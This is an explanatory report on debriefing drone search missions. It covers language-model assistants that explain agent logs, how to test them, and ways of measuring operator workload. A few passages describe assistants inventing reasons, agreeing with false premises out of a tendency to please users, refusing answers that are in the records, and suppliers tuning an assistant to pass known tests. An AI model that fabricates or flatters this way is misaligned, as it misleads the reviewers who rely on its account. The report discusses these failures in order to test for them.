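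A language model separate from the agent can still give useful explanations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, gave a language model a condensed description of an agent's behaviour, based only on the situations it had met and the actions it had taken. In their user studies, the model's explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. But a helpful explanation can be wrong about why the agent acted as it did. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) points out that even when the model receives the agent's decision rules, nothing guarantees that its explanation matches how the agent applied them.

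If the agent is itself a language model, like the one that assigns sectors to the drones, the team can ask it directly. But after landing, the agent usually has to write a new account from its saved transcript, so it too is interpreting records. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model's explanations of its own behaviour can be coherent but misleading, partly because models tend to agree with the user. It also argues that researchers should not treat one answer as conclusive, because a model may answer differently the next time.

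*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results, finding that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. In the test, an observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, with and without the model's explanation. The search team could use the same test. Suppose the agent says it sent drone 2 to the ridge because drone 2 had the fullest battery. Someone who has read this explanation should be better at predicting which drone the agent would send if drone 3 had the fullest battery. If they aren't, the explanation doesn't give them anything they can use on the next mission.

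For either kind of account, the team should ask for answers in the third person with the source stated, such as "drone 2's log contains a score of 0.62 for re-checking". This makes it harder to mistake a summary of the records for the drone's own testimony.

### How accurate the answers have been

Robotics researchers have tested language models on robot logs for several years, and accuracy has been a recurring problem. In *Explaining Autonomy*, Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) used retrieval-augmented generation to explain a robot's behaviour in a navigation test, and asked technical users to rate the explanations. According to Gu and colleagues, the explanations were clear but not consistently accurate. Scheltinga likewise writes that models often fail to give consistently good answers about robot logs, and tries further training as a remedy in *Personalising Explanations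 for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*.

The most informative test is in *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026), which used a home-assistance robot that could move between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas. The test covered 20 situations that might call for an explanation, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a faulty plan. Each situation had three versions, with three questions about each version, for a total of 180 questions with known answers.

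The simplest system gave one language model all the logs. HEXAR instead had a separate explainer for each part of the robot, such as navigation or planning. It checked whether any part had failed and, if so, used only that part's explainer. If nothing had failed, a language model chose the explainer from the wording of the question. A third system ran every explainer and had a language model merge the results.

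| System | Identified the cause | Included a false fact | Fully accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 seconds |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 seconds |
| HEXAR, one chosen explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 seconds |

In a debrief of 40 questions, a rate of 28 percent would mean about 11 answers with something false in them, compared with about three at HEXAR's rate. The merged system usually found the cause but also added errors from explainers unrelated to the problem. So a team should be wary of an assistant that offers every possible factor, even if the right one is on the list.

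HEXAR would probably do somewhat worse on a real mission than its result suggests. Its designers knew which parts of the robot they had to explain, and they gave the navigation explainer an extensive list of example failures, but a real mission can go wrong in ways that aren't on the list. The simplest system might do better today, because Love and colleagues used phi4, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and larger models are generally more accurate.

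Larger models do very well on questions of fact. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) describes a test with automatically generated questions about how the parts of robot software connect. The weakest model, GPT-4.1, answered 95 percent correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them correctly. The questions had definite answers in the material the models received, so the result is good evidence that a model can look up drone 2's battery level but weak evidence that it can explain why the drone turned.

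### How answers go wrong

A debrief assistant can invent an event. When Love and colleagues' robot failed to fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, the merged system gave the right cause but added that the plan had also been wrong because the robot had skipped the kitchen. The plan had no such fault, but a team that believed the explanation would look for a planning error.

Perhaps more often, the assistant invents a reason for an event that did happen. The search team's records show that the operator sent no command to drone 2 between 41:40 and 47:05, but they don't show why. An assistant might write that the operator "was focused on drone 3". That is plausible, and it could end up in the final report as a finding about the operator. The assistant should instead list what the operator did in those minutes and state that the records contain no reason.

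A question with a false premise can also produce a false answer. Suppose there was no order at minute 43, but someone asks, "Why did drone 2 ignore the order to return at minute 43?" A model that tends to agree with users may offer radio interference as the cause. People in a review ask such questions in good faith because they misremember, and an answer based on the false premise will strengthen the false memory.

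Jargon causes errors that are harder to notice. In search work, "POD 70" (probability of detection) means that searchers had a 70 percent chance of finding the hiker if the hiker was in the area. A model could easily misread this as a 70 percent chance that the hiker was there. The team should put a glossary in the context document and include its own abbreviations in any test of the model.

An assistant can also refuse to answer when it has the information. HEXAR did this once. The robot's plan for delivering a book left out the trip to the living room, and when asked why the robot hadn't gone there, HEXAR replied that it did not have enough information. It had chosen the navigation explainer when the fault was in the plan. This error is less dangerous than a made-up answer, but it may lead people to stop looking for an answer that is in the records.

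### An acceptance test

Before relying on an assistant, a team should test it with questions whose answers they already know. The search team can use the mission it has just reconstructed by hand. It writes 40 questions of five types and words each one in three ways, from vague to specific, as Love and colleagues did. This gives 120 answers to score. The results below are invented.

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer | Passed |
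|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up | What confidence did drone 2 give the heat source? | 0.55 | 36 of 36 |
| Calculation | How long after drone 2 left its sector did the order to return arrive? | 5 minutes 25 seconds | 23 of 24 |
| Recorded reason | Why did drone 2 turn instead of finishing its sector? | Re-checking scored 0.62 and continuing 0.58 | 20 of 24 |
| Not in the records | Where was the hiker at minute 41? | The records don't show this | 12 of 24 |
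| False premise | Why did drone 2 ignore the order to return at minute 43? | There was no such order | 7 of 12 |

An answer passes only if it meets three conditions:

- It contains the correct answer, or correctly states that the records don't contain one.
- It includes no false statement, even a minor one.
- Every entry it cites exists and supports the claim attached to it.

Two people who did not help build the tool should score the answers separately, without knowing which product or version produced them. In Love and colleagues' test, three of the researchers first agreed on how to treat ambiguous cases, then scored the answers blind and disagreed on about 1 percent of them.

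The assistant got 98 of 120 answers right by the test's pass criteria, or 82 percent, but this average is a poor guide to how the team should use it. The assistant is reliable for facts and arithmetic, but it made something up for half the questions that the records couldn't answer. The team could use it to find entries and calculate times, and leave questions about reasons to people with access to the scores and reruns. The team should set the pass mark for each type of question before the test, so that nobody lowers it to fit a product they already like.

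The team should also count wrongful refusals separately, because an assistant that always replied "the records don't show this" would get full marks on the fourth row and fail the first three.

The 24 answers in the fourth row come from only eight different questions and their rewordings, which is too few to establish that an error is rare. Even if the assistant had handled all eight correctly, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 31 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, the team would need 59 different questions without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Software can generate most of the look-up questions from the log, but people have to write the unanswerable ones, so the team should spend most of its effort on those.

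The team can also check the assistant by changing a copy of the log and asking again. If the team lowers the recorded confidence from 0.55 to 0.35, the assistant's answer should change to 0.35. If the team deletes the scores for drone 2's decision, the assistant should no longer be able to say why the drone turned, and if it still gives a reason, it has made that reason up.

The team should run the test again whenever the supplier changes the language model. The supplier may do this without notice if the model runs on its servers. The team should also withhold some test questions from the supplier, because a supplier that has seen them all can tune the assistant to pass.

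## Measuring the operator's workload

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, warned a military simulation conference that pilots who command several uncrewed aircraft could receive more information than they can use. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said (Trevithick 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). The Air Force has not made clear how many drones one pilot will manage, but past proposals range from three to eight for each crewed fighter.

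The search operator's six-minute delay could be explained by overload, boredom from having too little to do, a poor display or justified confidence in the drones. The remedies conflict, because removing one drone would help an overloaded operator but make a bored one more bored. Similarly, a louder boundary alarm might make up for a poor display but burden an operator who already had too many alarms.

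The six-minute delay alone can't show whether the operator was overloaded. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) points out that a slow response or a mistake may show that performance changed without showing whether overload, fatigue, stress or a different strategy caused the change.

No instrument measures workload directly. *ECG-Only Cognitive Workload State Classification in Laparoscopic Training* describes it as something researchers infer from ratings, performance and physiological signals. Alsanousi and Prabhu also distinguish the demand of a task from the effort a person puts into it, since a disengaged operator may put little effort into a hard task. Logs mostly show demand, physiological signals respond more to effort, and ratings reflect how the work felt. These measures can therefore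 give different results even when they all work properly.

### Asking the operator

The most widely used rating is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA developed in the 1980s. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on ratings of 10 possible workload factors from 16 experiments. The final index has six scales, each a line with 20 intervals that converts to a rating from 0 to 100.

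The person then sees the scales two at a time, in all 15 possible pairs, and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5:

score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

Suppose the search operator rates minutes 40 to 50 as follows.

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
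| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching did the task take? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance | How well did you do? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 40 | 1 | 40 |

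The products add up to 1,070, so the score is 1,070 / 15 ≈ 71. Mental demand and time pressure contribute the most, which is more informative than the total. The index has no agreed threshold for overload, so the team should compare the 71 with the same operator's scores for other parts of the mission.

Many users skip the weights and take the plain average of the six ratings. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* examines this version for patient monitoring. The operator's raw score would be 56, because the low physical demand rating now counts as much as each of the others. In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) criticise how the index derives its weights. Anyone who ranks the scales consistently gives them weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the lowest-ranked scale always drops out and the highest always counts for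 exactly a third, even if it accounted for nearly all of the workload. A team can use either version but should not switch between them.

The index has no scale for fatigue. According to NASA's manual, an earlier version with nine scales had one, but the developers found fatigue irrelevant to workload. A reviewer who suspects that the operator was tired has to ask about it separately.

In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, a simulated-flight study, participants filled in the whole questionnaire, including the 15 comparisons, on a tablet after every 20 minutes of flying. This took about 30 seconds, which may be too long in the middle of a search. The manual suggests playing a recording of the task afterwards and pausing it after each segment for a rating. In a helicopter simulation and a simulation of supervisory control, such ratings correlated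 highly with those people had given at the time. By then, however, the search operator knows that the hiker turned up in the sector drone 2 had left, and may remember those minutes as more hectic than they were.

Asking a single question is quicker than using a longer questionnaire. In a drone experiment reported in *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021), people took an average of six seconds to rate their workload on a five-point scale from under-used to overloaded. One-question ratings are less dependable, though, and if the operator gives one rating for a ten-minute period, neither method can show whether workload peaked at minute 43 or minute 46.

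### Watching the work

A secondary task measures the capacity the main task leaves unused. For example, an operator might press a key whenever a small light comes on. If the operator puts the main task first, slower or missed key presses suggest that the main task is taking more capacity. Each light gives a reading, perhaps every few seconds. But people may neglect the light because they find it pointless. A light also mostly tests whether the eyes are free, so it could miss the load from a complicated radio conversation.

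The secondary task also has to stay equally difficult throughout. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, participants flew a simulated aircraft, checked images for three drones, and memorised radio channels as their lowest-priority task. They scored worse on the channels in the harder missions, but those missions also required them to remember two unpredictable numbers instead of one predictable one. The drop in scores therefore doesn't show how much spare capacity they had while flying and checking images.

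A search team should not give its operator an extra task just to measure workload while someone is missing, but it can get some of the same information from routine tasks. For example, if the operator normally acknowledges a battery message within 8 seconds but takes 40 seconds at minute 43, the delay suggests the operator had little spare capacity then.

Response times to alerts work in a similar way, and the logs already contain them. But the log has no response time for an alert the operator never acknowledged, such as the heat alert at 40:53, and an average that left it out would make the operator look faster than they were. Errors are a cruder measure because most missions have few of them. Response times and errors can also both stay normal while workload rises, if the operator tries harder. Singh and colleagues also cite research in which performance was worst when people had either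 too little or too much to do.

Interaction logs can give a rough estimate of how busy the operator was:

busy share = time the logged jobs needed / time available

Drone 2 was outside its sector and uncorrected for 325 seconds, from 41:40 to 47:05. If the operator judged 12 images from the other drones in that time, at about 14 seconds each, and answered 6 radio calls of about 18 seconds, those tasks took about 168 + 108 = 276 seconds, or 85 percent of the time available. Reviewers can compare this with the same calculation for any other five minutes of the mission. The calculation misses work that leaves no log entry, such as studying the map, and assumes the operator did one thing at a time.

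Radio recordings may also help a team estimate the operator's workload. Alsanousi and Prabhu note that the pitch and loudness of speech can change with workload, and researchers have estimated workload from commands spoken to simulated aircraft. Speech can be measured only when the operator talks, and an overloaded operator may stop talking. Stress, emotion, accent, speaking style and microphone quality also affect the measurements. The evidence is too limited for a team to do more than listen for obvious changes.

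### Heart, eyes and brain

Recording bodily signals doesn't interrupt the task, and it covers periods when the operator neither types nor speaks. However, all of these signals also respond to things other than workload.

| Signal | Usual change as workload rises | Shortest useful period | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Several seconds | Movement, heat, emotion |
| Heart-rate variability | Falls | About a minute; five for some measures | Breathing, and whatever changes heart rate |
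| Pupil size | Widens | About a second | Light, screen brightness, direction of gaze |
| Gaze and blinks | Depends on the task | Under a second for gaze, a minute or so for blink rate | Screen layout, fatigue |
| EEG | More theta and less alpha activity | A few seconds | Head movement, facial muscles, fatigue |
| Near-infrared | More oxygenated blood behind the forehead | Several seconds | Head movement, thick hair, poor sensor contact |

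**Heart.** Mental demand shifts the balance of the nerves that control the heart. The vagus nerve, which slows the heart and varies the gap between beats, has less influence, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. A common measure of variability, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between neighbouring gaps. Gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds differ by 50, 60 and 40, so

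RMSSD = √[(50² + 60² + 40²) / 3] ≈ 51 milliseconds

A real calculation would use many more beats. A fall from 51 to 30 would be consistent with a heavier workload, but a change in breathing could also cause it.

Average heart rate may be a better measure of workload than heart rate variability, which is more complex. Alsanousi and Prabhu describe a driving simulation with 892 people in which average heart rate separated easy from demanding conditions better than variability did. In a small assembly study, RMSSD, a measure of variability, did not correlate with either ratings or performance, possibly because the tasks were too short.

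Heart rate is most informative when reviewers compare a person's readings with that same person's readings at other times. *Mental Stress Assessment and Clinical Application of Wearable Devices* reports heart rates from two surgeons who wore Fitbit wristbands during robotic prostate operations. As the less experienced surgeon performed more operations, their average and maximum heart rates fell and each operation took less time. The experienced surgeon showed no such trend. The newer surgeon may have found the work easier or become less nervous, and data from one learner aren't enough to tell which.

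Wristbands often record skin conductance too, which rises with sweating. In *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026), student pilots' heart rates rose briefly in the demanding phases of real flights, while their skin conductance and skin temperature increased steadily. The researchers interpret the steady increase as a build-up of fatigue, but a warm cockpit could produce a similar pattern.

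Pupils widen with mental effort. Alsanousi and Prabhu cite a meta-analysis of learning tasks in which harder tasks produced wider pupils (effect size *d* = 0.72). Light affects pupil size much more than effort does, so an operator's pupils may narrow when they look from a dark map to a bright thermal image, even if the work is getting harder.

Gaze patterns are less consistent. People often look at one spot for longer when they need more information from it, but Singh and colleagues' participants made more and shorter fixations in the harder missions, probably because they had more places to check. For a review, where the operator looked is more useful than any workload score calculated from gaze. Singh and colleagues fixed printed markers around their screens so that eye-tracking glasses could detect which part of the display a person was looking at. A similar record would show whether the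 search operator looked at drone 2's icon between 41:40 and 47:05, though a look wouldn't prove that they took in what the icon meant. If they looked at it four times without reacting, the team should examine the icon's design, and if they never looked, it should examine what held their attention elsewhere.

**Brain.** Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and software measures the signal's power in different frequency bands. Theta activity (4 to 8 cycles a second) over the front of the head tends to increase when people hold more in memory or must control their attention. Alsanousi and Prabhu consider frontal theta the best supported of all these signals, and they cite a meta-analysis that found a moderately large effect of workload on theta (*g* = 0.68, a measure similar to *d*). Alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles a second) usually falls as workload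 rises, but less reliably.

Even a well-supported signal may not appear in a particular task. In Singh and colleagues' search missions, neither theta nor alpha activity changed significantly. Only higher-frequency activity increased, and tension in the face and jaw muscles also produces voltages at those frequencies.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much comes back. Blood with and without oxygen absorbs the light differently, so the device can estimate how much oxygenated blood is reaching the front of the brain. This amount usually rises a few seconds after mental demand increases, and researchers have used fNIRS to compare surgeons' workload on simpler and more complex tasks. At very high workload the signal may fall again as people tire or give up, so a low reading could come from an operator who has almost nothing to do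 or from one who can no longer cope.

### Training a classifier

Because each signal is ambiguous, researchers often feed several into a classifier, a program that learns to label short periods as high or low workload. Singh and colleagues' study shows the usual steps:

1. *Record people under different workloads.* Fourteen people each flew four eight-minute search missions, two easy and two hard.
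2. *Cut the recording into windows.* Six-second windows give 80 per mission.
3. *Calculate features.* For each window, software computes numbers such as heart rate, pupil size and the power in each EEG band.
4. *Attach a label.* Windows from hard missions receive the label "high" and the rest "low".
5. *Fit the classifier.* One simple kind multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers "high" if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the labels as well as possible.
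6. *Test it.* The classifier labels windows that it did not see in training.

The classifier can only learn what the labels represent. Labels based on task difficulty are easy to produce, but they treat a hard task as equally demanding for everyone. In *Towards a Unified Modality-Agnostic Multimodal Framework for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2026), 11 people did easy and hard versions of three tasks. The version determined the label, and the NASA-TLX served only as a check. The classifier may also learn some other difference between the versions. For instance, Singh and colleagues' hard missions involved sharper turns, so a classifier could have detected the physical work of steering.

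Workload labels can also come from performance. Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot mental workload analysis in the A320 traffic pattern*, combined heart recordings from simulated airliner flights with flight performance scores. If performance determines the label, a pilot who struggles but flies well will be recorded as having had a low workload.

Ratings come closest to the person's own experience, but people use scales differently. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, corrected for this. Their pilots rated workload from 0 to 10 after each manoeuvre, and the researchers calculated

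adjusted rating = rating − pilot's average − manoeuvre's average + overall average

They labelled a result above zero "high" and one below zero "low". Suppose ratings average 5.6 for landings and 4.9 across all manoeuvres. A pilot whose ratings average 6 and who rates a landing 7 gets 7 − 6 − 5.6 + 4.9 = 0.3. A pilot whose ratings average 3.5 and who rates a landing 5 gets 0.8. Both landings count as high, and the one with the lower rating has the higher result. This correction improved the workload classifier's score to 0.60, from 0.52 when the ratings were split at the middle. It also changed the meaning of "high" to harder than expected for this pilot on this manoeuvre, so a landing that every pilot finds exhausting could still be labelled "low".

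### Why accuracy falls on new people, days and tasks

Singh and colleagues tested their classifiers in several ways. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Data used for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Windows picked at random from the same people and missions | 74.8% |
| The same people's later missions | 59.6% |
| People the classifier had never seen | 57.4% |
| Later missions of people whose early missions were in the training data, along with other people's | 59.8% |

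The random test is the easiest because neighbouring windows resemble each other. If a window from 12:00 is in the training data and the one from 12:06 is in the test data, the classifier can succeed by recognising that stretch of the flight. On later missions, most combinations of sensors no longer clearly beat chance, and heart measures alone did best. Even the lower figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best of 49 combinations of sensors and algorithms, and the researchers chose the features after analysing everyone's data, including the test data.

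Xu and colleagues tested their workload classifier in real aircraft. Thirty-five pilots flew a Cessna 172 with an instructor, wearing a chest strap that measured heart activity and a wristband that measured skin conductance and temperature. Each pilot performed a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, and the flights produced 135 usable segments. The researchers trained the classifier on 34 pilots, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pilot. The best version used only skin conductance and labelled 60 percent of the segments correctly. Its macro F1, which weights the high-workload and low-workload classes equally, was also 0.60, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

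When training and test data came from the same pilot, the best score rose to 0.79. But the windows were 30 seconds long and started every 10 seconds, so a test window could share 20 seconds with a training window. When the researchers instead withheld a pilot's whole segment and trained on that pilot's other three, the best score was 0.39, worse than guessing. This is partly because the labels are relative to each pilot's own average, so withholding a "high" segment leaves mostly "low" ones to train on and biases the model toward predicting "low". Personal calibration may still work, but it would need many more flights from each pilot.

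Xu and colleagues consider debriefing the most plausible near-term use of their system. It would add little at present, because the classifier predicted ratings that the pilots had already given in a few seconds. Sensors could be more useful for finding the hardest moment within a segment, but the study could not test this because each rating covered a whole manoeuvre.

Studies often report much higher accuracy. Xu and colleagues list a real-flight EEG study of 10 pilots that reported 92 percent accuracy for three levels of workload. The study used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This method often puts data from the same pilot in both the training and test sets. Some studies that tested on new people also report higher accuracy than Xu and colleagues did. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* cites an EEG system that reached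 82.6 percent on pilots who were not in its training data, though in a simulator.

People differ in resting heart rate, sweating and brain signals, and a classifier can easily mistake these differences for workload. Subtracting each person's own average removes some of the differences. The same person also changes from day to day with sleep, caffeine, medication and the position of the electrodes, and researchers now test for these changes separately. *DARE-EEG* (2026) uses a public dataset in which 15 people did the same set of tasks in three sessions a week apart, and the classifier must label a session left out of its training data. Moving to a new task may be harder still, because a classifier trained on pilots in steep turns has learned from people gripping the controls, while a drone operator mostly sits and watches.

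A team considering such a product should therefore ask how accurate it is for people who were not in the training data, on a different day, doing work like the team's own. If the supplier has only one figure, it probably comes from an easier test.

### In the field and in the simulator

Alsanousi and Prabhu found no signal that is both specific to mental workload and easy to use in the field. They rate heart measures as ready for field use, preferably alongside information about the task. They consider near-infrared measurement and EEG of frontal theta suited to laboratories and advanced simulators. Portable EEG and pupil measurement are between these two groups in readiness for field use, and suit training centres where someone can control the lighting and check the sensors.

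*Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used EEG from 22 pilots in real flights, with only six gel-free electrodes. But recording a signal in an aircraft is easier than interpreting it. Xu and colleagues got usable heart data from a chest strap in 91 percent of time windows and usable data from a wristband in all of them, yet their classifier was wrong about 40 percent of the time on new pilots.

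For a real search, the team should start with the measures that take the least effort from the operator, which are the share of time the logs show the operator was busy, response times to routine messages, and a NASA-TLX rating for each phase straight after landing. A chest strap costs about $90 and could be added if the operator agrees to wear it and to the limits on who sees the data. The team would also need to match the strap's clock to the console's and record for a few minutes at rest before take-off. Eye tracking is more practical for a drone operator than for a pilot because the operator sits in front of fixed screens. It would work well in an office with steady light but poorly in the back of a vehicle with the door open.

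EEG, near-infrared sensors and secondary tasks belong in the simulator, where the team can use them in tests that would be dangerous on a real search. To find out whether one operator can manage four drones, the team can have each operator run the same simulated search with two, three and four drones, varying the order between operators so that practice and fatigue don't distort the comparison. The team can then see at what number of drones ratings, response times and missed boundary crossings get worse together.

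## Interpreting workload data fairly in a review

Suppose the search operator wore a chest strap, and a classifier has labelled each of the mission's 90 minutes as overloaded or not. The operator was truly overloaded in 9 of them. The classifier catches 80 percent of overloaded minutes and wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest:

correct flags = 0.80 × 9 = 7.2

wrong flags = 0.15 × 81 = 12.15

share of flags that are correct = 7.2 / 19.35 ≈ 37 percent

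So it flags about 19 minutes, of which about 7 are correct. Most flags are wrong because there are nine times as many ordinary minutes as overloaded ones, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the ordinary minutes can produce more flags than correctly flagging most of the overloaded ones. A flag still raises the chance that a minute was overloaded from 10 percent to 37 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to under 3 percent. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask the operator about a minute, but a poor basis for telling them they were overloaded.

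Real classifiers can be much less accurate. The one that Xu and colleagues tested in aircraft was wrong about 40 percent of the time on new pilots. At that error rate, the search team would get about 38 flags, of which 5 would be correct.

A label of "truly overloaded" also may not reflect a person's actual workload. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) simulated the supervision of robots and took its labels from software that calculates workload from a list of tasks and timings, so a classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce the software's calculations.

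### From a flag to a finding

Subtracting a personal baseline, the operator's own resting level, removes some of the wrong flags and might, for example, cut them from 15 to 8 percent. The team has to measure the baseline in a calm period, because a reading from the tense minutes before take-off would make later overload look normal.

A second measure of workload helps most if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose a routine message arrives every minute, and the operator is slow to acknowledge it in 70 percent of overloaded minutes and 10 percent of other minutes.

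| Evidence | Minutes selected | Truly overloaded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19.4 | 7.2 | 37% |
| Classifier with personal baseline | 13.7 | 7.2 | 53% |
| The same, and a slow reply | 5.7 | 5.0 | 89% |

The last row holds only if errors in the two measures are independent. Breathing rate would be a poor second measure because stress can raise it along with heart rate. The stricter rule also misses 4 of the 9 overloaded minutes, so the team can't conclude that the rest of the mission was easy.

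The operator's recollection can then confirm or overturn a flag. Before revealing the flag, reviewers should ask an open question about that minute, such as "What were you doing at minute 43, and what had you put off?" If the operator remembers judging images during a long radio call, that fits the slow reply to the battery message. The team could then write that image checks and radio calls probably overloaded the operator, who did not notice drone 2 leave its sector. If the operator had just carried a generator up a flight of stairs, the team should drop the flag.

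*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a real case in which the cause of overload was identified from recollection. At a US Army training site in November 2021, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of ground robots and drones, some of them simulated. Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

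In the debrief, one of the two commanders recalled feeling "red lined" when they had to pick vehicles by hand. The automatic assignment mixed real and simulated vehicles, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. One shift with this problem produced 25 overload estimates, the commander's second-highest count. A reviewer who saw only the count might have suggested using fewer robots, but the commander's recollection was evidence of a problem with the assignment software.

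Nobody had an independent measure of overload, so the 3.2 percent can't be checked. Much of the input was also missing. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the bad readings with random values around the average. Both commanders had also helped develop the system. Before discussing any workload score, reviewers should ask how much of it came from the operator and how much from the software's assumptions.

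### Stress, fatigue, effort and boredom

Several states can produce a fast heartbeat or a slow reply, and they call for different remedies.

| State | Typical signs in the records | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| High workload | Several jobs at once, unanswered messages piling up | Fewer or simpler jobs |
| Stress | Fast heartbeat even while waiting | Removing the source of pressure |
| Fatigue | Replies that slow over the shift, even in quiet periods | Breaks, shorter shifts |
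| Physical effort | Fast heartbeat during or just after movement | Discounting those minutes |
| Low engagement | Slow replies with little else to do | A more active role |

Stress and workload can differ widely, as the swarm exercise shows. At 14:20 in one shift, a commander rated their stress at 67 out of 100 while only waiting for a colleague to launch the mission plan. The software estimated their workload at 36. At 14:50 the commander was assigning vehicles by hand, and the software's estimate rose to 52 while the stress rating fell to 18. Adams and colleagues suspect that in other periods stress inflated the software's estimate of physical workload, which relied heavily on heart and breathing rates.

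### When the measures disagree

*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the research, favours combining workload measures but warns that they are difficult to reconcile. The way the measures disagree can also be informative.

If performance holds steady while workload ratings rise, the operator may have little capacity left for a surprise, so good performance alone doesn't justify adding a fourth drone.

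Performance can also fall while ratings stay the same. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, concluded from three experiments that ratings depend more on how many tasks a person is doing, and respond less than performance does when tasks compete for the same mental resources. Checking images and watching a map both rely on vision, so combining them could cause more missed events without feeling much harder. The operator may be unaware of the lapses or unwilling to admit them. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* notes that experts may play down their workload if they expect consequences for admitting it.

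Workload ratings sometimes rise without a clear change in physiological signals. In a strategy-game experiment in *HRV-Based Multimodal Physiological Signal Monitoring Using Wearable Biosensors in Human–Computer Interaction*, multitasking raised people's ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration, but heart-rate variability did not differ significantly. *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* compared skin conductance with ratings on six scales and found correlations between −0.06 and 0.35, none significant. A flat physiological trace is therefore no reason to doubt an operator who reports that a period was difficult.

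A physiological sign of workload can reverse when a task is hardest. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a listening task in which pupils narrowed at the highest difficulty while frustration rose sharply. People may have been giving up. A reviewer who took narrow pupils as a sign of easy work would have mistaken the hardest level for an easy one.

### What to change

The finding about minute 43 suggests two changes. Since image checks and radio calls filled most of the operator's time, another volunteer could take the calls, or the drones could hold back images that aren't urgent. Since the operator missed an icon crossing a line, the display could show a boundary alert that stays until someone acknowledges it. To limit the number of alerts, the team could remove battery messages that require no action. Trevithick reports that General Cropsey, discussing drones that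 fly with fighters, similarly said the pilot's view of the battle should be like a phone, complex inside but simple to use.

Sharing work can shift the load rather than reduce it. In the last shift of the swarm exercise, two commanders split the area between them. One said this lowered their workload, but the other said it raised theirs because they had to talk more and coordinate near the dividing line. Only the commander who reported a lower workload wore sensors, so the sensor data alone would have made the change look like a success.

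Before deciding how many drones an operator can manage, the team needs a pattern across missions and operators, and then a simulator test. It also shouldn't assume that removing a drone mid-mission immediately reduces workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, workload ratings tended to be at least as high as when the number stayed the same. When it rose by two, ratings tended to be the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

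With jumps of eight or more, these differences in ratings disappeared, while accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator, and that designers might deliberately use large changes to clear leftover workload. These suggestions go well beyond the evidence. They had predicted that larger jumps would produce larger deviations in workload, but found smaller ones. They report no significance tests, and watching a seven-second clip is very different from running a search.

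### Who may see and use the data

Before anyone puts on a sensor, the team should agree on who will see the data and how long to keep it. A sensible arrangement is for the operator to see their own data first and the reviewer to see only the minutes under discussion. The rest of the team hears the finding, and managers hear what needs to change. The team can delete the raw signals once it has agreed on the finding, perhaps within 30 days. Deleting them is easier if the team stores them apart from the drones' logs, which it may have to keep for six months or more.

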